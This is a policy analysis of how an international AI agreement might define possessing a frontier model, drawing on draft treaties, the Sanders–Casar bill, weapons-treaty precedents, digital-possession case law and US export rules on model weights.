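# What counts as possessing a frontier AI model under an international agreement

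## The parts of a frontier model and the case for limiting who holds one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That definition is too loose for a legal text, so drafters usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make the model, and regulate models above it. Several groups have drafted such rules, some of them for adoption by many states at once. Some drafts restrict only the making of new models. Others would also ban possession, so they need to define what possessing a model means. Possession is fairly easy to define for a rifle or a kilogram of plutonium, which sits in one place. It is harder to define for a model, which is a set of files, because thousands of people can hold identical copies and many more use the model without holding any file.

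A drafter could define "possession" in at least four ways. Under a custody definition, a party possesses a model if it holds a copy of the weights, the numbers set during training. An access definition covers any party that can obtain the model's outputs on request. An operation definition covers whoever runs the model, and a control definition covers whoever could run it without anyone else's consent. The same company can be a possessor under one definition and not another because of how developers build and deliver models.

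### What training produces

Current frontier models are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most of the calculation is multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is noise. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output was from the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words of text.

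Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put this into legal language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Parameters here are the weights and some similar numbers called biases. Pre-training sets the weights using large general datasets. Post-training is any later training, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

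When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the developer has them as a set of files. Frontier models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

To run the files, which is called inference, an operator needs code that specifies how the network combines the weights, and chips to do the arithmetic. The code is small, and for many models it is public. The chips are the main expense. A disk can store the weights, but to get answers at a useful speed the operator has to load them into the fast memory attached to AI chips, and a frontier model usually needs more of that memory than one chip has. A person can therefore keep a complete frontier model on a drive without having the means to run it. That person possesses the model under the custody definition but not under the operation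 definition.

Holders also alter their copies. Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the files smaller and the model a little or a lot less accurate. Pruning removes some weights or whole components. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, which changes the weights a little and can add a skill or remove a refusal to answer. Each of these methods produces a different file, and an agreement has to settle whether it is still the same model. In distillation, a developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first without copying any of its weights.

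### How people get the use of a model

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weight files under guard and does not publish them. Anyone who buys or steals a copy can run the model as the developer does if they have the necessary chips.

Most other users use a frontier model through an API, which sends their requests over the internet to a model on someone else's machines. The user receives the output, the weights stay on those machines, and the developer can refuse a request or close the account. A chat app works the same way for the user.

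Cloud services make it harder to say who possesses a model. A customer may store a copy of the weights on machines rented from a cloud host and run it there, or the host may keep a copy under licence from the developer and sell access to it. In either case, one company owns the disks that hold the files, while another may have the sole right to decide who runs them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. After that, the developer cannot shut the model down, because anyone with the files can copy, alter and run them for as long as they have working hardware.

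### Why limit possession as well as training

Training a frontier model is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They measure computing capacity in NVIDIA H100 chips, each of which performs at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A single H100 at full speed would need about 128 years for this training, and a thousand at half speed would need about three months. A developer therefore needs a large hall of specialized chips and the electricity to run them, which is why Scher and colleagues think that states could verify a limit on training.

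A finished model can be copied without the resources needed to train it. Sending a one-terabyte model over a fast office connection, at one gigabit per second, takes a little over two hours and leaves the original intact. A limit on training no longer helps once a state has trained a model in secret, a developer has finished one shortly before an agreement takes effect, or a thief has obtained the files, because the model can then spread from holder to holder without another training run. A limit on possession would give governments a legal ground to demand that holders delete it.

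Scher and colleagues nevertheless do not restrict possession, a choice they say assumes that training will stop before anyone produces a dangerous model. They write that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and that controls on inference would be more invasive. They say the same holds for a model that can substantially automate AI development, since faster research could make up for restrictions on hardware.

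Whether a limit on training is enough therefore depends largely on whether such a model already exists. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, have in effect said that one does. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes their statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research and development. If the sponsors are right, MIRI's own reasoning implies that a limit on training alone is not enough. That would not by itself justify adding a ban on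 possession, because governments could instead restrict inference by controlling the chips, without restricting who holds the model files.

The main argument against a possession limit is that governments could hardly enforce it. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, says software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the institute would work mainly through hardware. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them with machines from a single company, ASML. Inspectors can monitor these companies, but they have no comparable way to track a file that someone has already downloaded. Even a government that deletes its copies in front of inspectors may have kept one.

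A possession limit also means losing more uses of AI. Scher and colleagues aim to preserve access to current AI, which people use for ordinary work, but a ban on holding models could take away some of the models people already have. Whether that loss is justified again depends on how dangerous one thinks those models are.

### The verbs in three texts

Drafters have handled the point differently in three texts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two AI policy researchers, wrote a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence in 2023. MIRI's draft followed in November 2025 and would start with the United States and China. The Sanders and Casar bill is domestic and has not become law, but it would also set American policy on international agreements.

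| Text | What it forbids | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" | 10^24 FLOP of training compute |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Developing or deploying superintelligence; training above set limits | 10^24 FLOP for training, 10^23 for post-training |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as introduced | Building or deploying superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a "precursor" trait | Capabilities, with a separate pause on work at 10^25 operations or more |

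Miotti and Wasil define "compute" and "whistleblower" but not "possession". The list names deployment and use separately, so possession presumably covers something else, most likely holding a copy that nobody is running. The treaty's lower tier supports this reading. For models between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, states would regulate only "development and use", so someone holding an idle copy of such a model would have no duties.

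Another clause could support counting access as possession. States would have to rehearse emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from proliferating, and Miotti and Wasil give withdrawing API access as an example. API customers do not have the weights, so a lawyer could argue that if cutting them off stops proliferation, access to outputs is a form of proliferation, and possession should be defined to include it. An opposing lawyer would reply that these customers use the model, and that the treaty already has a verb for using. The text does not resolve this, so the answer would depend on what "possess" means in law generally.

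Article I of MIRI's draft allows only parties to the agreement to "own or operate" chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, but the institute's summary of the fifteen articles includes no limit on holding a model. A model from before the agreement would stay legal to keep. Any further training on it would count as post-training, which is free of oversight up to 10^22 FLOP and forbidden above 10^23. Between those figures, the trainer would have to report code, data and estimated compute, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The owner of a copy of DeepSeek-R1 could add at most about a fortieth of the compute used to train the original. A related treaty draft on the website If Anyone Builds It has nearly the same definitions and does not define possession.

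This leaves a gap when somebody trains a model in breach of the limits and a third party ends up with a copy. The training run is a violation, and MIRI's draft presumes that unauthorized development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Governments would have to address the third party's copy under the general ban on activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, a phrase that does not fit mere storage well.

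Possession was a late addition to the American bill, at least in public. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026 as a ban on development and deployment, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar likewise wrote that no person or entity may "develop or deploy" superintelligent systems in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that preceded the bill text. The summary gave a new federal agency the task of supervising the destruction of superintelligence. Destroying a model means deleting every copy, so the agency would need to know who has one, but nothing in the summary made it an offence to have one.

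The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on building or deploying superintelligence and a pause on work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. A different clause covers possession. In Reason's paraphrase, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Any superintelligence would presumably have at least one of these characteristics, so the clause would also apply to anyone who possessed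 a superintelligence.

The penalties reach 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Including recklessness matters more for possession than for the other prohibited acts, because a person who downloaded a model may have no idea what it can do and can't tell from the file, while a company that develops one will normally have tested it.

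### What a downloaded copy would mean

DeepSeek-R1 shows why the choice of verb matters. It was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well above Miotti and Wasil's threshold, and their treaty makes no exception for existing models. On a literal reading, everyone with a downloaded copy would be a possessor, including the company that runs it for customers, the university laboratory that studies it, and the student who downloaded it once and forgot about it. Each member state would have to prohibit all of them from keeping it. The same applies to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that Scher and colleagues put at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

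Whether a model crosses the compute threshold can also depend on how operations are counted. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for R1 in an 8-bit format. If an 8-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 32-bit one, R1's total falls to roughly 10^24, and a holder could dispute which side of the threshold it is on. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations either in the format used or converted to 16-bit, whichever gives the higher number.

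Under MIRI's draft, the same student could keep the copy. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the model falls below the 10^25 threshold for the pause, and the student's position would depend on whether R1 has a precursor trait. A prosecutor and a hobbyist could disagree in good faith about what a phrase like "deceive humans" means.

A training-compute threshold has a further weakness when the agreement bans possession. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match R1 with less than 10^24 FLOP about 15 months after its release. It would then be legal to hold the newer model but not R1, though the two were equally capable. MIRI would restrict the research that drives this trend. Miotti and Wasil propose no such restriction and rely on a yearly conference that can revise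 the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover the newer model, but it would also make it illegal to keep older models that people had downloaded lawfully.

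## What possession and control mean in existing treaties and in law on digital files

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty bans possession without defining it, so governments and courts would look to older law, where they would find several meanings. The diplomats who negotiated the bans on chemical and nuclear weapons distinguished between owning a weapon, holding it, having it on one's territory and being able to fire it. In the nuclear case, they argued over these distinctions for years. Criminal courts developed their own doctrine of possession for things like guns and drugs, but it fitted computer files less well.

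### Chemical weapons: owner, holder and host

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the acts it prohibits. In *Article I*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, member states promise never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain" chemical weapons, or to transfer them to anyone, directly or indirectly. They also promise not to use them, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do what the convention forbids.

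The verbs apply at different points in a weapon's life. "Otherwise acquire" covers getting a weapon in any way other than making it, such as by purchase, gift or capture. "Stockpile" covers building up a store. "Retain" covers a state that keeps weapons it obtained before it joined. That verb would matter most for AI models. If someone downloaded DeepSeek-R1 before an agreement took effect and still has it, only a ban on retaining or possessing it would apply, because they did not develop or acquire it after that date.

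The convention's next paragraph requires each member to destroy the chemical weapons it "owns or possesses" and any in a place under its "jurisdiction or control". The convention defines none of these words. In their ordinary legal sense, an owner has title to a thing and a possessor holds it, so a state that lends shells to an ally still owns them while the ally possesses them. Either owning or possessing a weapon is enough to create the duty to destroy it. Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make and enforce rules, which a state has over its own territory. Control of a place is actual power over it, such as an army has over land it occupies.

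The location test applies regardless of who owns the weapon. If state A keeps shells in a depot it leases in state B, A must destroy them because it owns and possesses them, and B must destroy them because the depot is on its territory. Neither state's duty relieves the other of its own. B would have the same duty if a private militia had hidden the shells in B, and the paragraph does not make that duty depend on whether B's government knew about them.

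A third paragraph deals with weapons that a state abandoned on another member's territory, where the state can remain responsible for weapons it no longer possesses. The Japanese army left large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War. Although Japan did not physically hold them for half a century, it has accepted the duty to destroy them, and its teams do so in China with China's consent.

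In the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's text of the *CWC*, the same formula of ownership, possession and location also covers factories that make chemical weapons. A treaty on AI models could use it for both weights and hardware. A developer's home state would then be responsible for the developer's copies wherever they were, and so would the state where the servers are. How much a host state could do about the files on a rented machine is a separate problem.

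"Control" is much harder to define in nuclear law than in this convention, because in nuclear law it refers to the weapon itself rather than to a place.

### Nuclear weapons: who can fire

In 1961 the UN General Assembly set the terms of the nuclear debate with a resolution, proposed by Ireland, that used the word "control" without defining it. The resolution called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons to others, and states without such weapons would neither make them nor acquire control of them.

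The United States was then keeping nuclear warheads in Europe for its allies to use in a war, and it was proposing to go further with the Multilateral Force. A *New York Times* article included in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018) describes a plan for 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles, which several allies would own jointly and man with mixed crews. The missiles could be fired only if the American president and at least two other leaders gave the order. West Germany offered to pay 40 per cent of the cost, the same share as the United States. It would have owned part of the fleet, had sailors aboard and had a say in firing the missiles, but it could never have fired them alone. Whether that made West Germany a nuclear power was the main issue in the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

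The rival drafts set opposite rules. Both appear in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who attended the talks. The American draft of 17 August 1965 would have barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, and from taking any other step that would raise the number of states or organizations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". It would have allowed the Multilateral Force, because no new party could have used the weapons independently.

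The Soviet draft followed five weeks later. It barred transferring nuclear weapons to the "ownership or control" of non-nuclear states or giving those states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" of them. This applied even to military units under an alliance's command, so a German sailor on one of the 25 ships would have put both governments in breach. The draft also forbade nuclear states to pass on information that could help others use the weapons.

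American officials feared that the Soviet wording covered more than the planned fleet (Alberque 2017). Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff wrote in October 1965 that he would read the wording as prohibiting NATO's existing arrangements unless there was an understanding to the contrary. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked about this, the Soviet ambassador replied that the draft was aimed only at stopping proliferation, but the Americans were not sure they could rely on that answer.

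In March 1966 the United States proposed defining control as the "right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision" of a state that already had them. Under this definition, an ally could host, pay for and guard a weapon without controlling it, provided that an existing nuclear power had to agree before it was fired. Because the definition includes "ability", an ally that could in practice fire the weapon alone would have control even if it had promised in writing to ask first.

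The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, attacked the definition of control in Geneva on 28 April 1966, and the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Meeting* (1966) contains his full argument. He objected that the definition left out possession, handling and disposal. Under it, he said, West Germany could obtain nuclear weapons, keep them, move them freely, load them into its missiles and fly with them, and would need consent only to fire them. He added that the Americans had used the word far more broadly in 1946 and 1947, when they told a UN commission that control of atomic weapons included their production, ownership, handling and disposal. He also argued that a treaty that really kept weapons away from non-nuclear states would not need a veto over firing, so the veto was evidence that the drafters expected those states to obtain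 them.

William Foster, the American delegate, did not answer the point about handling that day. He said his delegation had already refuted the charges, and asked what the Warsaw Pact did, since Eastern European armies had Soviet-built launchers that could carry nuclear warheads.

Roshchin's description was partly accurate. The White House had stated in November 1965 that custody of all warheads for allies remained with the United States. But an American official conceded in a declassified memorandum at the National Security Archive that allied forces did transport American nuclear weapons and attach them to missiles and planes, "although under our control". An officer on the Joint Staff had cleared a public statement denying this, reasoning that a weapon not yet keyed to fire was not a nuclear weapon, only an expensive piece of iron with uranium in it. The official thought this would "scarcely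 be a politically defensible definition". The holder of a frontier model could similarly claim that a file on a disk is only a list of numbers until someone loads it onto chips, but that claim would probably be no easier to defend.

The two sides settled in the autumn of 1966 by giving up their most ambitious positions. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from September records Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko asking Rusk whether they could agree that no nuclear power would transfer weapons to a non-nuclear state, either individually or through its membership of an alliance. According to Alberque, the Soviets then dropped their proposed bans on "participation", "access", information about use and "emplacement" in allied territory. The United States accepted a text that ruled out the jointly owned fleet.

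The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or "control over such weapons", to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. The negotiators left out the American definition of control and did not adopt another.

They did make the class of recipients very wide. Shaker reads the phrase as covering individuals, companies, international bodies, a UN peacekeeping force and even another nuclear power. Egypt, then the United Arab Republic, wanted to add the words "in any form whatsoever", because a transfer might be a gift or a sale, permanent or temporary, and might convey all or only some of an owner's rights. The American and Soviet delegates replied that the text already covered every form. Companies share models in similarly varied ways, by licence, lease and joint venture, so a drafter could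 usefully borrow Egypt's list.

The negotiators also had to consider what happens when a lawful holder becomes part of a larger entity. The United States told its allies that a federated European state could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France if it took over all their external security, but that a multilateral body could not receive weapons. A treaty that licensed certain companies to hold models would raise the same question whenever one company bought another.

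### NATO's weapons under each reading

The table shows how four texts apply to two arrangements. In the first, American bombs are stored at an ally's air base in American custody. The second is a jointly owned fleet whose missiles may be fired only with American consent.

| Text | What decides the matter | Bombs at an ally's base | Joint fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| US amendments, 1966 | Whether the ally can fire without a nuclear state's decision | Allowed | Allowed |
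| Soviet draft, 1965 | Whether the ally owns, controls or uses the weapons, or takes part in any of these | Forbidden on the reading that worried Washington | Forbidden |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Whether anyone transfers the weapons or control over them | Allowed in peacetime, according to NATO states; disputed by many others | Forbidden if the fleet owns the warheads |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Possession, control, or presence on a member's territory | Forbidden | Forbidden |

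The permissive reading of the NPT comes from answers that the United States wrote for its allies and gave to the Soviet delegation in April 1967. According to these answers, deploying nuclear weapons on allied soil involves no transfer of weapons or control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty would no longer bind. The Soviet delegation did not comment on the answers, and the United States treated its silence as acceptance. American government lawyers Fisher and Meeker (1966) had earlier reached a similar view in *Revised Draft Language for a Non-Proliferation Treaty*, concluding that the wording would "not disturb existing bilateral relationships" for arming West German and other allied forces in wartime.

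One superpower's silence did not bind the other members. Several non-aligned states objected that stationing weapons on another country's soil was a loophole, and one delegation asked how anyone could guarantee that the host would not gain access to them. The dispute continues. The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* reports that many members consider stationing the weapons and training the host's pilots to be a transfer, and taking part in decisions about the weapons to be control. NATO states answer that a transfer requires both physical presence in another state and a handover of control. The treaty leaves "control" undefined, so its wording fits either view reasonably well. Both superpowers may have been willing to sign only if the word was left undefined.

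Some hosts could also refuse to let the bombs be fired, under what negotiators called a two-key system. Shaker argues that this veto is not control, because it does not let the host make the final, positive decision to fire. It only protects the host against unwanted use from its own territory. In this sense, control is the power to make something happen, so a government or company that can only switch a model off would not control it.

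The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, bans its members from possessing or controlling nuclear weapons and, in a separate clause, from allowing anyone to station them on their territory. The stationing ban applies to a member regardless of who could fire the weapons. A country that joins with another country's nuclear weapons on its soil must ensure their prompt removal, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a member hosting chemical weapons to destroy them. No NATO state has joined the nuclear treaty, so the stationing clause has not yet settled anything about NATO's bombs.

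A hosting ban raises its own question of whether it covers things in transit. In 1967, Latin American states banned the storage and deployment of nuclear weapons in their region, but the commission that prepared the treaty stated that the treaty did not address transit by outside powers. The Soviet Union called this an "obvious loop-hole". Transit would matter more for models, because data cross borders far more often than ships carrying nuclear weapons cross a country's waters, and a model file sent from one continent to another may pass through equipment in several countries. A clause against hosting models would need to specify how long a copy must stay in a country before it counts as hosted there.

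### Digital files: possession, knowledge and access

Criminal law punishes individuals, so a prosecutor usually has to prove something about a person's mental state as well as where the object was. Lawyers in the United States and other common-law countries distinguish two kinds of possession. A person has actual possession of a thing when it is under their direct physical control. A person has constructive possession when they lack physical custody but have the power and the intent to control the thing, perhaps through somebody else.

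The US Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Henderson v. United States* in 2015. Tony Henderson had surrendered his guns to the FBI and was then convicted of a felony, which made it illegal for him to possess them. He wanted them to go to a buyer of his choice. The court allowed such transfers in principle, but not to someone who would give the guns back or follow his orders about their use, since he would then have constructive possession of them. A company that stores its model weights with a contractor but still directs how they are used would be in a similar position.

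The doctrine also fits rented storage. Someone who keeps a file in an online account possesses it because they can open, copy and delete it, even though the storage provider owns the disk. The provider physically holds the file but may not know what it is.

Once people began viewing material online, the main difficulty in deciding possession became whether they knew they had a copy. A web browser typically saves the images it displays in a folder called the cache, so that pages load faster on later visits. The user doesn't ask for these copies and may not know they exist. In cases about illegal images of children, American courts had to decide whether users possessed these cached copies. In *United States v. Tucker* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who regularly emptied his cache, because he knew about the files and had control over them. In *United States v.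 Kuchinski* (2006), another appeals court refused to hold a defendant responsible for thousands of cached images, because the prosecution had not shown that he knew about the cache or could access the files in it.

Under this rule, two people could deliberately view the same image, and only the one who knew that browsers save copies would possess it. New York's highest court went further in *People v. Kent* (2012) and held that deliberately viewing an image online was not possession under state law, which required some further act such as saving or printing. Within months, the legislature extended the law to anyone who knowingly accesses such material to view it. Congress had made a similar change to federal law in 2008.

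European governments had taken the same step in the Lanzarote Convention of 2007, a Council of Europe treaty on protecting children from sexual exploitation and abuse. Article 20 lists producing, offering, distributing, procuring and possessing child sexual abuse material, and also "knowingly obtaining access" to it online. The Council of Europe (2008) explains that the access clause targets people who view images online without downloading them, because the offences of procuring and possession do not cover them. The person must intend to visit a site that offers the material and know that it is there, so an accidental click is not an offence. Governments may opt out of the access clause when they join, which suggests that not all of them wanted it.

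Legislators limited "possession" to things a person can store, delete or pass on, and covered viewing under a separate term, "access", with its own knowledge requirement. A treaty on AI models could make the same distinction, but it would need to define "access" more carefully. Someone who views an illegal image has received all of the prohibited material, whereas an API customer has received only the model's answer. An engineer who can log in to a remote server and read the weight files is a closer parallel to the viewer. A treaty that prohibited "access to a model" without defining the term could be read to cover the engineer, the API customer, or both.

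### Four relations for a model treaty

A drafter can now choose among custody, access, operation and control, or combine them as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines ownership, possession and location.

Custody is closest to the ordinary meaning of "possess" and to the convention's "retain". It is a fact about files, so inspectors need not interpret contracts or guess at intentions. It also covers the idle copy that a thief might take or a government might use later. Roshchin's 1966 objection that a party already holding the thing needs only to break a promise to use it also supports custody. The objection is stronger for models than it was for bombs, because American guards stood between the allied pilot and the warhead, while anyone with suitable hardware can run an unencrypted weight file.

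The argument for covering access is that a person can benefit from a model, or do harm with it, without holding the weights. The Lanzarote Convention is a precedent for treating access as an offence separate from possession. But frontier models, unlike child abuse images, have a lawful mass market. If access to outputs counted as possession, everyone who uses a frontier model through a chat app would be a possessor, and the drafters would have to write exceptions for nearly all of them.

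Operating a model corresponds to "use" in the weapons treaties. A model does nothing until somebody runs it, so a rule about running it targets the activity that causes harm and does not cover archives or forgotten downloads. The rule's weakness is that a holder who is not running the model today complies fully but could start tomorrow.

The party with control is the one that decides what is done with the model. A developer with that authority has control even when a subsidiary holds the model or it is stored on rented machines, much as Henderson could constructively possess guns that were in someone else's custody. A courier or storage company does not have control. An API customer whose provider can refuse any request would not have it either, at least under the American test of 1966.

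A treaty that bans a model for everyone cannot simply copy that test. Under the test, a state had control if it could fire without the agreement of an existing nuclear power, but a total ban leaves no lawful holders whose consent could count. If control instead meant the power to run a model without anyone else's consent, two companies could each hold half of a password, and neither would control the model even though they run it together. The drafter would have to add that parties who can run a model jointly each control it, or that only the consent of an international authority counts.

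Whichever relation the drafter picks, the weapons treaties are a poor guide on some points, mainly because a file can be copied without being lost. When a state transfers a warhead, its own stock falls by one, and an inventory will show the gap. A state that sends weights abroad can keep its own copy, so there is no gap to find. Lending differs too. The United States could let an allied crew load a bomb and take it back the same evening, but a borrower who has held unprotected weights for a few hours may still have a copy after returning the original.

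Deleting copies of a model also limits its holder less than destroying chemical weapons does. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than two decades to destroy their declared stockpiles, finishing in 2023, and each tonne they burned or neutralized reduced the amount that could be used. Deleting 99 of 100 copies of a model reduces the number of places from which it could leak, but the last copy can do everything the others could, and its holder can make 99 more in an afternoon.

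Backup services and storage systems also copy files automatically, as browsers did in the cache cases. Nerve-gas shells are not duplicated this way, so whether a holder knows about a copy matters more for models than it has in arms control. An agreement could combine the two bodies of law by requiring a state to delete every copy found on its territory, whether or not it knew of the copy, and making it a crime for a person to knowingly keep one.

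## Holding weights that are encrypted, divided or openly released

Under the custody definition, a party possesses a model if it holds a copy of the weights. To apply this, drafters have to decide how much of the model the copy must contain, whether the party must be able to use it, whether the party must know it has it, and how long the party must hold it. A strict rule would count holding any part of the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy, for any length of time, even unknowingly. A loose rule would count only a complete, readable copy that the party knowingly keeps in storage.

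| What the party has | Strict rule | Loose rule | Overreach of the strict rule | Loophole in the loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted copy on a disk | Possesses | Possesses | Covers a forgotten download | Deleting one file makes the copy incomplete |
| Automatic backup | Possesses | Does not, until it finds out | Penalizes a firm for what its software did overnight | Firms gain by not looking |
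| Copy in chip memory only | Possesses | Does not | Covers equipment that handles the data for a moment | A model can run for months with no stored copy |
| Encrypted copy, no key | Possesses | Does not | Covers storage firms that cannot read the file | A state can collect copies and wait for the keys |
| Key, no copy | Possesses | Does not | Treats a short number as a frontier model | The owner can leave the files with a friend |
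| One of several parts | Every holder possesses | Nobody does | Covers someone who stopped a download halfway | Partners can divide a model and still run it |

Neither rule works well as a whole, but a drafter can be strict about one element and loose about another.

### An American definition of model weights

The United States has defined model weights in law once, for export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, created a control numbered 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered the "parameters" of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It defined parameters as "any value learned during training", with weights and biases as examples, which left out the code and anything the developer chose by hand, such as the number of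 layers. The definition set no minimum quantity, so read literally it covered even a small part of a weight file. The count of operations included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data.

The threshold of 10^26 was a hundred times higher than the 10^24 in MIRI's draft and in Miotti and Wasil's. The bureau explained that controlling the weights of models below 10^26 would have been ineffective because such weights were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

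The rule required a company to get a licence for three kinds of transfer. An export sends the weights out of the United States, a reexport sends them from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives them to a new user, or puts them to a new use, within one foreign country. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The rule waived the licence requirement in such cases for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, so a foreign engineer at an American laboratory could open the weight files without a licence. The rule also covered weights that a developer had trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

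For most of the world, officials would have refused the licence by default. One exception distinguished between the owner of the weights and the place where they were stored. Under the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the legal text in a public archive of AI policy, companies from the allied places could keep controlled weights in most other countries without a licence, but only in a facility that met set security standards. The exception did not cover China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

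The control never had any practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days before that date the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because the department had not yet gone through the procedure for repealing it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

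The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists control 4E091 among the provisions removed. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the legal definition of "model weights" was removed too. The new rule restricts chips, including those in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Treaty drafters can therefore use control 4E091 only as a source of wording.

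Export law needs some adapting for a ban on possession, because it regulates movement and the ban also has to cover copies that never move. Under export law, a company in the United States could hold as many copies of a model's weights as it liked, and a copy already abroad needed no licence until someone moved it or passed it on.

### Backups and copies in memory

Companies routinely hold more copies of a file than they intend to. Cloud storage services commonly keep data in several buildings so that a fire in one does not destroy it, and backup software takes a snapshot every night. A developer that deletes a model from its main storage may still have months of snapshots that contain it. Some backup systems also lock each snapshot until a set date so that criminals who break in cannot erase it, and even the company's own administrators cannot delete it before then. An agreement that required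 immediate deletion would put such a company in breach over a copy it could not delete.

Requiring knowledge protects a company that honestly overlooked a backup, but it also rewards one that avoids checking. American export law addresses this by defining knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Under that test, a developer with nightly backups would know that it had copies of its own model, but a student whose old laptop once synchronized a folder to an online account probably would not.

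A drafter could combine this test with a duty to search. Holders might have 90 days from the start of the agreement to find and delete their copies, and a short period to delete or report any they found later. The duty could be heavier for developers and cloud hosts than for private individuals, who rarely know what their devices have saved.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights of a one-terabyte model must be divided among at least 13 chips when it is loaded. The weights disappear from memory when the power goes off, but a company that serves a model to customers keeps it loaded for weeks or months at a time because reloading it causes delay. If the definition of possession covered only copies in storage, an operator could fetch the weights over a network from a disk abroad and run them from memory for a year without counting as possessing the model.

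American courts have faced the same problem in copyright law, where it matters whether someone has made a copy. The statute requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration". In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), a federal appeals court held that loading a program into a computer's memory makes a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), another appeals court held that a cable company had not made a copy when its equipment kept each piece of a programme for at most 1.2 seconds.

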